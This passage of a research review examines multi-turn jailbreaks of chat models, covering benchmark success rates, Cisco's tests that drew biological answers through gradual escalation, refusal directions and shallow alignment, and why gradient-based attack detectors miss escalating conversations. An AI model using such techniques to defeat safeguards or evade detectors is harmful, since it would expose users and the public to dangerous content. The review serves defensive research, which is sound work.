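| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
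| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Crescendo ranked fourth on GPT-4o under the original settings and first under the strictest. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half with a smaller budget, while Foot-in-the-Door kept most of its success rate until the other judges scored its answers. Much of the apparent progress since 2024 came from longer searches or more lenient scoring.

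Requiring three judges to agree removes many false successes, but it also rejects a real success whenever one judge misses it, so the strictest figures may be too low. Multi-turn attacks still worked under controlled conditions, and the best method reached a 25.2% success rate on GPT-5 within ten interactions. GPT-5 was much more resistant than GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues caution that results for commercial models can reflect added safeguards as well as the model's own refusals.

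Their other experiments suggest that a conversation helps partly because the attacker learns from the model's answers. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in response to the model's earlier answers, while the other three methods plan their messages in advance. Crescendo was much less successful when its way of writing messages was replaced with another method's, and changes to the rules for retrying mattered less. Several runs of one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as the same number of runs with different strategies, so random sampling supplied much of the variety that more elaborate methods try to design.

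The main comparison has no single-turn method, so it shows which conversations work best but not whether they beat an equal number of separate requests. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *MultiBreak*. They assembled 10,389 prewritten conversations covering 2,665 harmful aims and compared some of them with single prompts for the same aims, using one attempt each. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns.

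However, the comparison is biased towards the conversations. A different system wrote the single prompts, so the two sets differ in more than length. Song and colleagues also built their collection by keeping conversations that had worked well on a panel of models. They report the largest gain, 44.8%, among the five categories in which single prompts did worst. Some of those categories probably had low success rates by chance, which would exaggerate the improvement.

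Their repeated trials are more informative about how the number of attempts and the choice of judge affect the results. They ran each conversation up to ten times and scored the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and with a small GPT model. The results below are for GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from 2025. The second row replays conversations from the Scale AI collection.

| Source of conversations | Llama Guard, 1 trial | Llama Guard, 10 trials | GPT judge, 1 trial | GPT judge, 10 trials |
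|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1.9% | 4.4% | 55.2% | 66.3% |
| Scale AI | 40.2% | 55.7% | 70.1% | 82.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 7.8% | 18.0% | 63.9% | 83.6% |
| RedQueen | 6.2% | 21.8% | 58.2% | 93.0% |
| MultiBreak | 74.8% | 88.4% | 80.4% | 93.2% |

Under the GPT judge, MultiBreak leads RedQueen by 22 percentage points after one trial, but the lead almost disappears after ten. Under Llama Guard, the gap stays close to 70 points. For CoSafe, changing the judge affects the result far more than running ten trials instead of one.

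Human checks do not settle which judge to trust, because a judge that works well on one model can fail badly on another. On answers from GPT-4.1 mini, people agreed with the GPT judge 91.3% of the time and with Llama Guard 79.2% of the time. On answers from a small DeepSeek model, people agreed with the GPT judge only 13.4% of the time, because it missed almost everything they considered harmful. They agreed with Llama Guard on 77.2% of those answers, but it flagged 60% of the harmless ones.

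People wrote the conversations in the Scale AI rows in 2024 to attack protected versions of a small open model. They could not adapt them to GPT-4.1 mini, but at least 40% worked on the first trial under either judge. The attackers had evidently found weaknesses that were not specific to one model or defence.

### Cisco's tests in 2026

Cisco, which sells security products for companies that use AI, has tested more recent commercial models. In May 2026 its researchers reported a general test of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used about 30,000 single-turn prompts and more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

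Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in multi-turn conversations. The success rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from similarly low rates to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. The highest multi-turn rate was 88%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on cut that rate roughly in half.

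Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly immune in the scripted test, but Gemini 3 Pro, a later model from the same company, failed against a different set of conversations. The results do not contradict each other, because the models and methods differ, but they show that a model's resistance in one test does not guarantee that the company's later models will resist a different one.

Attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts. Extra attempts at the same request cannot reduce the chance of at least one success, so either the two parts of the test used requests of different difficulty, or the longer conversations made these models more cautious. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, it tested each model in fewer than about 100, enough to detect the increase for Gemini but too few to distinguish between models whose rates differ by a few percentage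 points.

In July, a Wall Street Journal investigation reported that Cisco had also tested biological topics. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, the researchers got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, and obtained potentially dangerous answers. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told the Journal that every model remains at least partly vulnerable to someone who keeps trying.

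The finding suggests that escalation can work on a subject that developers guard closely. The news accounts omit how many conversations failed, how the models responded to single requests and who judged the answers. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, gives an attack success rate of 88% in the headline. This matches the highest rate in Cisco's general test in May, so it may not be a result for biological requests.

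## Measurements inside the model

The experiments on role framing did not establish whether a model that answers a disguised request no longer detects the harm or detects it and answers anyway. The same question arises when a model starts complying late in a long conversation. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the answer in the numbers it computes before it writes each token.

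### Activations, directions and projections

A chat model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which depends on that token and the text before it. In Llama 3 8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The activations change from one prompt to the next, while the model's weights stay the same.

An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the activations for harmful and harmless requests tend to fall in different parts of this space, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures how far along it the point lies.

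Two numbers are enough for an example. Suppose that activations average (1, 2) for harmless requests and (4, 6) for harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) once scaled to length 1. The projection of an activation h = (h₁, h₂) is

h · v = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

This gives 2.2 for the harmless average and 7.2 for the harmful one. A new request at (3, 3) has a projection of 4.2, slightly nearer the harmless average. A request at (7, 0) also has a projection of 4.2, although it is far from (3, 3), because differences at right angles to the direction don't change the projection.

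If activations project further onto a direction when requests are harmful, that is only a correlation. Something else about the requests, such as their length or tone, might explain the difference. A stronger test is to keep the prompt fixed, move the activation along that direction and check whether the answer changes.

### Shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. They argued that safety training changes little beyond these opening tokens, a problem they called shallow alignment.

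To measure depth, they compared the chat model with its base model, the version that has had only pretraining. For a request x and an answer y, the divergence between the two models at token t is

Dₜ = Σ π_chat(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log [π_chat(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_base(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over every token w that could come next. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. If the chat model gives one of them a 99% chance and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chances are 50% and 40%, it is about 0.02.

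Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence between the chat model's and the base model's next-token predictions along complete harmful answers written by another model. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found a similar decline in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as its base model would.

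Even without refusal training, base models continue an answer the way it began. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal, the share of harmful answers from the Llama 2 base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining rarely go on to help.

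The opening of a reply can also lead a model to produce harmful content. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered the harmful requests when it generated its own opening. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. Ordinary chatbot users usually cannot write the start of the model's reply, but they can try to make a compliant opening more likely.

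The probability of a complete answer shows why an improbable answer can be easy to finish:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ … yₙ | x, y₁)

Training can make a whole answer unlikely by reducing only the chance of its first token. If that chance falls from 50% to 0.1%, while the chance of completing the answer after that token stays at 80%, the chance of the whole answer falls from 40% to 0.08%. But if the model does produce the first token, it is as likely as before to complete the answer.

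Shallow alignment therefore offers one reason why repeated attempts work, since each attempt draws a new opening at random. Qi and colleagues applied an earlier attack's sampling settings to Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured a success rate of 54.9% on the same set of requests. Shallow alignment may also help explain the 2023 experiments on competing objectives, in which instructions about the form of a reply ruled out an ordinary refusal by blocking the words that training had made most probable.

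Later tokens still have some protection. Even with 40 harmful tokens already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to produce a harmful answer in 43% of cases. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that partly written harmful answers became easier to tell from harmless ones as they grew longer. The difference appeared mainly in the model's activations at the special markers that normally introduce the assistant's reply, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer. The answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that the model still carries information about the harm partway through an answer, but that the information has little influence on what it writes next.

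### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals do not normally start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning does not correct this, because it scores responses the model generates itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

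Bach and colleagues propose a cause in the training process itself. Training adjusts the weights by following a gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would most quickly reduce the loss. They define the size of the gradient from token t as

G(t) = ‖∂ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / ∂θ‖

where θ stands for all the weights. They argue that G is larger for early tokens for two reasons. An early token depends on less preceding text, so the training signal passes through a shorter chain of computation. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that shape them receive contributions from many terms of the loss. On this account, training ends while the later part of the response is still close to the base model.

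The second reason is doubtful as it stands, because a chat model uses the same weights for the opening as for every other position. A simpler explanation is that the size of a gradient depends on how surprising the target token is. If the model gives the target token a probability p, the gradient of −log p with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The first word of a refusal might have a probability of 5% under the base model, which gives a gradient of −0.95. Once that word is in place, the next might have a probability of 95%, which gives −0.05. Training would then change the opening most, because the rest of a refusal is already likely once it has begun.

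A measurement by Qi and colleagues fits this explanation. When they further trained the chat model on harmful answers, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, which were also the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model rates as more probable than the chat model does. Harmful contexts had about 45 near the start of a response and 35 after 15 tokens, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words. The count is hard to interpret as a sign of missing training, because it is highest where training changed the model most. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so the version change may explain some of the differences.

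They then made these tokens less likely while Llama 3.1 8B was generating text. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of an answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The intervention caused this drop, but it also pushed the entire output much further from the base model, so the result does not show that these particular tokens were responsible.

How shallow the alignment is can vary even when models are trained one token at a time, because it also depends on the choice and order of training examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100.

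### From one refusal direction to several

Shallow alignment describes where in a response safety training has its effect. Other researchers have looked for what triggers the refusal before the response begins. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all since superseded. In each model they found one direction that separated harmful from harmless instructions and strongly affected refusal.

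Removing the component of the activations along that direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused. Increasing that component made them refuse harmless ones, including a question to Gemma 7B about the physical benefits of yoga. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation, since the request stayed the same. Removing the component also left scores on most tests of general ability nearly unchanged, as expected if refusal training changes behaviour and leaves knowledge in place.

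Users of a commercial chatbot cannot edit its activations, but a prompt can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues took one string that jailbroke a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and appended it to 128 harmful requests. The activations' projection onto the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. The model components that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the added text. This shows one way that wording can switch off a refusal, though the test covered only one string and one very small model.

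The interventions can't establish the "single" in the title, because other directions might also control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model tested. A cone here is a set of directions made by mixing a few basic ones in non-negative amounts, which in two dimensions would look like a wedge. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that they affected refusal in the same way as the original one.

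*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that the model lacks an ability or needs more information. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like the rest. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a core set of features that all the kinds share, and say that other features shape the style of each refusal.

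The later findings therefore change the geometric description of refusal more than the practical lesson. Refusal has several components, but they appear to share a mechanism that a single intervention can change. A defence that only strengthens this mechanism would also make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### Harmfulness and refusal can come apart

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last fixed marker that chat software adds before the reply.

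The informative cases were the mistakes, when a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. For each case, Zhao and colleagues calculated

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where h is the activation, μ₁ is the average for harmful requests that the model refused, μ₂ is the average for harmless requests that it answered, and cos measures how closely two activations point the same way. A positive score places the request nearer the first group.

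At the end of the user's message, most harmful requests that the model went on to answer scored as harmful, and most harmless requests that it went on to refuse scored as harmless. By the final marker, the scores had reversed and matched what the model was about to do. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers. The pattern suggests that the model first represents whether a request is harmful and then, separately, whether to refuse it.

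To test for causation, the researchers took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added the question of whether the request could cause harm. Moving the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "no" to "yes", while moving them along the refusal direction left it at "no". A greater tendency to refuse could not explain the change to "yes", because "yes" is the opposite of a refusal.

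Zhao and colleagues then examined three kinds of jailbreak: persuasion, ready-made prompt templates and strings of optimised text. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. In those cases the model still represented the request as harmful, and the failure occurred at a later stage. This is consistent with competing objectives, though the measurements do not show which other objective prevailed. The harmfulness signal also changed very little after further training taught the models to accept harmful instructions.

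The harmfulness signal may therefore be a better basis for a detector than the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues built one that performed about as well as Llama Guard 3, or better. But its usefulness depends on attacks leaving the signal intact.

### How escalation comes to look harmless

This kind of signal seems to disappear in at least some escalating conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examined Llama 3 8B and the version hardened with circuit breakers. Automated Crescendo attacks, run 20 times for each of ten forbidden aims, succeeded 64.2% of the time on the ordinary model and 54.2% on the hardened one. The researchers then studied in detail the five conversations they had conducted by hand.

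Researchers took the final forbidden answer from each conversation and fed it back into the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The words of the answer never changed, so any difference in its activations had to come from the context. To interpret the activations, the researchers trained a classifier on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single exchanges. The classifier correctly labelled more than 99% of tokens from unseen single exchanges.

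As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the classifier tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The number usually fell most when they restored the first earlier exchange, although a conversation about firearms was an exception. With the full history, the answers looked more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones. The same answers looked much more harmful when a direct request replaced the conversation.

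Two further tests were used to identify which part of the conversation caused the effect. Putting the whole exchange into a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect did not require the model to treat the earlier answers as its own. This is evidence against a literal reading of the commitment principle, in which a speaker feels bound by past agreement. Hiding the model's earlier answers increased the harmful share in some conversations but had much less effect in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more.

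These results support the following explanation of gradual escalation. No message contains enough explicit harm to trigger a refusal, so the model keeps answering, and the context makes the forbidden text look ordinary. This would also explain why the hardened model failed, since its defence acts when activations resemble those of harmful single exchanges.

The evidence has a serious gap, which the researchers acknowledge. Their classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so it might have detected some other change over a conversation, such as in length or tone. A useful control would be to test it on long, openly harmful conversations. If it labelled those harmless too, its readings would be weak evidence that the attacks disguise harm. All five conversations were also successful attacks, so they cannot show whether the activations would have looked different had the model refused.

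These findings seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness could remain detectable during a jailbreak. Both teams studied Llama 3 8B, so the choice of model may not explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues tested single prompts, which usually still contain the forbidden request, while an escalating conversation may never state it. The teams also took measurements at different tokens. If *Any-Depth Alignment* is right that the answer's tokens give a weak signal, the harm might still have been detectable at other tokens in the escalating conversations.

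Role framing and gradual escalation may therefore defeat a refusal in different ways. Under role framing, the model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, while under gradual escalation it may not represent the harm at all. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but no study has yet compared the two techniques on the same requests with the same measurements.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

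A model could also give way because it has taken on a different character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested this idea on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editors to ghosts, and answer the same questions in each role. They then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average activation in the model's default persona, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is responding much as it does in its default persona.

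The researchers then tested prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering the activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers, and often the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless reply. Steering the other way slightly raised the rate of harmful answers. The persona therefore has some causal influence on safety, at least when the jailbreak works by changing the persona.

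Drift can also happen without an attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI has a self. The wording of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but little of the change from the previous turn. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on a slow build-up, although the latest message also reflects what came before.

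To test whether drift is linked to harm, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, combining 2,750 openings with 440 questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also matters, as the model gave harmful answers more often when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

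Drift is a less convincing explanation for jailbreaks that seek technical instructions. Requests for explanations and practical how-to answers kept the models near the assistant end. In one test, Qwen began as a character who sold illegal financial information, but several ordinary requests for explanations brought its activations back to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half the samples. A user who escalates through technical questions may therefore keep the model in its usual persona throughout and succeed because that persona is willing to help.

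The same may be true of professional framing. Roles such as researcher, lawyer and consultant lie close to the assistant end of the axis, so a model could adopt one without drifting much. Part of this closeness seems to come from pretraining, since base models steered towards the assistant end described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The closeness might help explain why the persona added less than the scenario and the closing instructions in the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, though they used different models and did not measure the axis.

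Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose the direction in the earlier example pointed towards the assistant and τ were 5. The activation (3, 3), whose projection is 4.2, would move by 0.8 along v to (3.48, 3.64), and any activation with a projection already above 5 would stay where it was. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama in this way cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Because the jailbreaks worked so often before capping, more than a quarter of the attempts would still have succeeded.

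### Detecting an attack from its gradients

If a conversation makes a harmful answer look ordinary, a detector that reads the model's internal signals may fail as well. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with GradSafe, a detector that other researchers had designed for single prompts. GradSafe calculates how a set of safety-related weights would have to change to make a compliant reply more probable. Harmful requests tend to call for similar changes, so the detector compares each new gradient with a stored average from known harmful requests:

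S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

A higher score means a closer match. To apply the detector to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored each user message or group of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages together.

The detector's AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 in a comparison of the 537 human-written attacks in the Scale AI collection with 183 harmless conversations written by a Gemini model. It fell to 0.76 against 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs.

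Real users discuss sensitive subjects, play roles and give technical instructions, all of which can resemble an attack. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. A manual check found jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample, so some of those flags may have been correct, but correct flags are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The table gives the AUC against the WildChat conversations. The Crescendo row covers 149 successful automated attacks.

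| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Adding context made detection worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few that reveal the attacker's purpose. This cannot be a general rule, because scoring all the messages together worked best on Qwen, though still barely better than chance. When the detector combined several messages on Llama, successful Crescendo attacks scored lower than ordinary conversations. Reversing the scores would not solve this, because the detector would then miss the human-written attacks.

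Scoring one message at a time gave the best result in the table, but it would still be hard to use. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless conversations, it caught 51% of the human-written attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 200 flagged conversations would be an attack.

The detector did not read the model's answers, where the forbidden content of a Crescendo attack usually appears. Its failure therefore shows that the user's messages contained little evidence of harm, but the model may still have had an internal sign of it. Llama Guard 3, which its designers meant to read answers as well as prompts, also did worse than chance under the same restriction. Waiting for the answer would give a detector more evidence, but by then the model may already have written part of what the user wanted.

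### From open models to commercial chatbots

Almost all of these measurements come from open-weight models, because outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Most of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 72 billion. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three was a frontier model and that they ran all of them without reasoning. In a reasoning model, a compliant first word in the answer may matter less if the intermediate text has already determined whether the model refuses. A compliant first word could also matter just as much at the start of the intermediate text. Researchers cannot tell which is true from measurements on ordinary chat models.

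Researchers have found refusal directions in several model families from different companies, so larger systems plausibly have something similar. But findings from one model may not carry over to another. The gradient detector lost most of its power between two open models of nearly the same size. Language may also matter. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that Arditi and colleagues first demonstrated the single direction in English.

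The interventions show that changing an activation can change a refusal, but they don't establish that ordinary jailbreaks work the same way. A user changes only the text, which may affect the model in many other ways. The direct test for gradual escalation would be to restore the harmfulness signal during a successful jailbreak and see whether the model starts to refuse. Activation capping comes closest. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with the same user messages and got safer answers, but they restored the persona, not the harmfulness signal. Developers have the access needed to run the direct test on their own commercial models.

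## Mathematical limits on refusal by training

Every experiment described so far tested particular models, so better refusal training might have stopped the attacks. Several research groups have used proofs to examine whether that is possible even in principle.

### A mixture of two behaviours

The best-known argument comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a blend of two sources of text, one that writes unwanted sentences and one that writes acceptable ones. If P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the two sources give to a text s, the model gives it the probability

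P(s) = αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)

where α is the weight of the unwanted source before the model has read anything. On this view, refusal training makes α very small.

The formula covers whole texts, including the part the user writes, and this gives the context its influence. Once the model has read a context s, Bayes' rule gives the odds that its next sentence comes from the unwanted source:

odds = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

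Training fixes the first factor, but the user's text determines the second. If each sentence in the context is ten times as likely under the unwanted source as under the acceptable one, six sentences cancel an α of one in a million.

The next premise is that the two sources are distinguishable at a rate β. In text drawn from the unwanted source, each new unit raises ln(P₋/P₊) by more than β on average, however long the text already is. Wolf and colleagues use sentences as their units. If the average over all such texts of n units is more than βn, at least one text must also exceed βn. For that text,

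ln(odds) > ln[α / (1 − α)] + βn

The unwanted source is certain to be the more likely one when the right-hand side is above zero, which happens when

n > ln[(1 − α) / α] / β

With β = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, an α of 10⁻⁶ requires about 28 units of context and an α of 10⁻⁹ requires about 42. Training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the required context by only half, because each unit of context multiplies the odds of the behaviour again.

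The argument also needs the unwanted source to keep behaving badly whatever comes before it. Otherwise a user could shift the odds towards that source and still get a refusal. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 to +1 and assume that the unwanted source's average score never rises above some negative number γ. Their full theorem says that some prompt will bring the whole model's average below γ + ε if it has a length of

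(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

This is a stricter target than even odds. With β = 0.5, α = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, it takes about 35 units.

The theorem also extends to some common defences. If the developer samples m answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the required prompt length grows by ln(m)/β, which is about nine units for 100 answers when β is 0.5. A safety instruction placed before the user's text adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length.

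In a conversation, the model's early replies come mostly from the acceptable source and shift the odds back toward it, so the user has to write more. This doesn't fit gradual escalation well, because compliance became more likely when Russinovich and colleagues restored a model's own earlier answer. Unlike a refusal, a helpful answer on a neighbouring subject may not be evidence for the acceptable source, even if it breaks no rule.

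### Do real models fit the premises?

The mixture premise is almost trivial by itself, because anyone can split a model's output into two parts, for example by sorting the sources of its training text into two groups. The substantive assumptions are that the parts stay distinguishable and that one of them stays bad.

Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities on Llama 2 models, using a copy fine-tuned to show an unwanted trait as a stand-in for the unwanted source. For low agreeableness and anti-immigration views, ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 per sentence. In the agreeableness test on Llama 2 13B Chat, the fitted values implied that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behaviour, which is close to the number it actually took. This is encouraging for the theory, but the tests covered only personality and opinions, and a source of dangerous technical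 instructions would also have to get the content right.

The same experiments suggest that training can offset its own benefit. The estimated β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. In the simplified bound, a fivefold increase in β cancels a fivefold increase in ln(1/α), so a developer could make a behaviour far rarer without lengthening the context needed to bring it back. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

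Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a similar account on Llama 3.1 8B in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave the model up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered as, say, a narcissist would, then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. A formula based on the log odds between the persona and its absence predicted the model's answer probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98 on held-out data across five personas.

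However, later examples added less evidence than earlier ones, and the log odds rose as the number of examples raised to a power below one. If that power were one half, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer would multiply the required context by about 2.25, instead of by 1.5 as it would if evidence accumulated at a constant rate. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds when β declines slowly. But if the total evidence that any context could supply were capped, a small enough α would keep the odds below even, however long the context.

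It is harder to settle whether training can remove the unwanted source altogether. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so any finite text is possible unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. But the theorem requires a coherent source that a prompt could bring forward, and a text can be possible without belonging to one.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) offer more direct evidence in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In controlled experiments, they suppressed an ability with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, then tried to restore it with examples in the prompt, as in many-shot jailbreaking. A Bayesian formula predicted when the ability would return. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to make a behaviour less likely without removing it. Filtering the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* describes for biological threats, should come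 closer to removal, because the user would have to supply the knowledge that the model never acquired.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting context length might work as a defence in theory. Their bound gives a length at which some prompt is certain to succeed, but they acknowledge that shorter prompts may also succeed. If that length is only a few sentences, as they estimate, any limit short enough to help would also make the chatbot useless.

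Screening the context looks more promising, at least within the mathematical model. The text that shifts the odds is much more typical of the unwanted source than of the acceptable one, so a filter with good estimates of both could readily detect it. Real attackers aren't limited to such text. The user's messages in successful Crescendo attacks contained little that the gradient detector could use, so the text in the proof is probably easier to detect than a careful human conversation.

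### Why preference training leaves a remainder

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, trace the remaining harmful answers to the penalty in preference training for moving far from earlier behaviour. Without this penalty, the model could drift into refusing everything. If r is the reward, λ the strength of the penalty and π₀ the reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, the ideal result of training is

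π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp[r(x, y)/λ] / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential of a finite number is never zero. Any answer that was possible under the reference model therefore stays possible, however low its reward.

Suppose that the reference model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and that each harmful answer scores 10 points less than a refusal. Ideal training would reduce the harmful share to about one in 200,000 with λ = 1, and to about one in 4.4 billion with λ = 0.5. The penalty explains why the share is above zero, but not why some trained models still answer several per cent of harmful requests. Those failures more likely come from inaccurate rewards on some prompts, or from training that never reached the ideal result.

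*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward a model can achieve for a given divergence from its base model. Choosing the best of several sampled answers came close to that limit in a test on safety data. Developers may therefore have little room to increase reward through better algorithms without moving the model further from its base.

Su and colleagues also prove a theorem about jailbreaks. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is the information the user wants, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume that the concept determines which answers are possible, while the query changes only their probabilities. They also assume that alignment does not eliminate the harmful answers, which is part of what the theorem concludes. They define a jailbreak as a query that raises the total probability of harmful answers to a threshold p. At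 that threshold, an attacker needs about 1/p attempts to get a harmful answer.

If an attacker can shift the probabilities by a distance of up to ε, the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

1 − γₛ × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

where n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful. The chance is taken over the different models that training might produce. The factor γₛ measures how strongly training concentrates those models in the region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible distributions.

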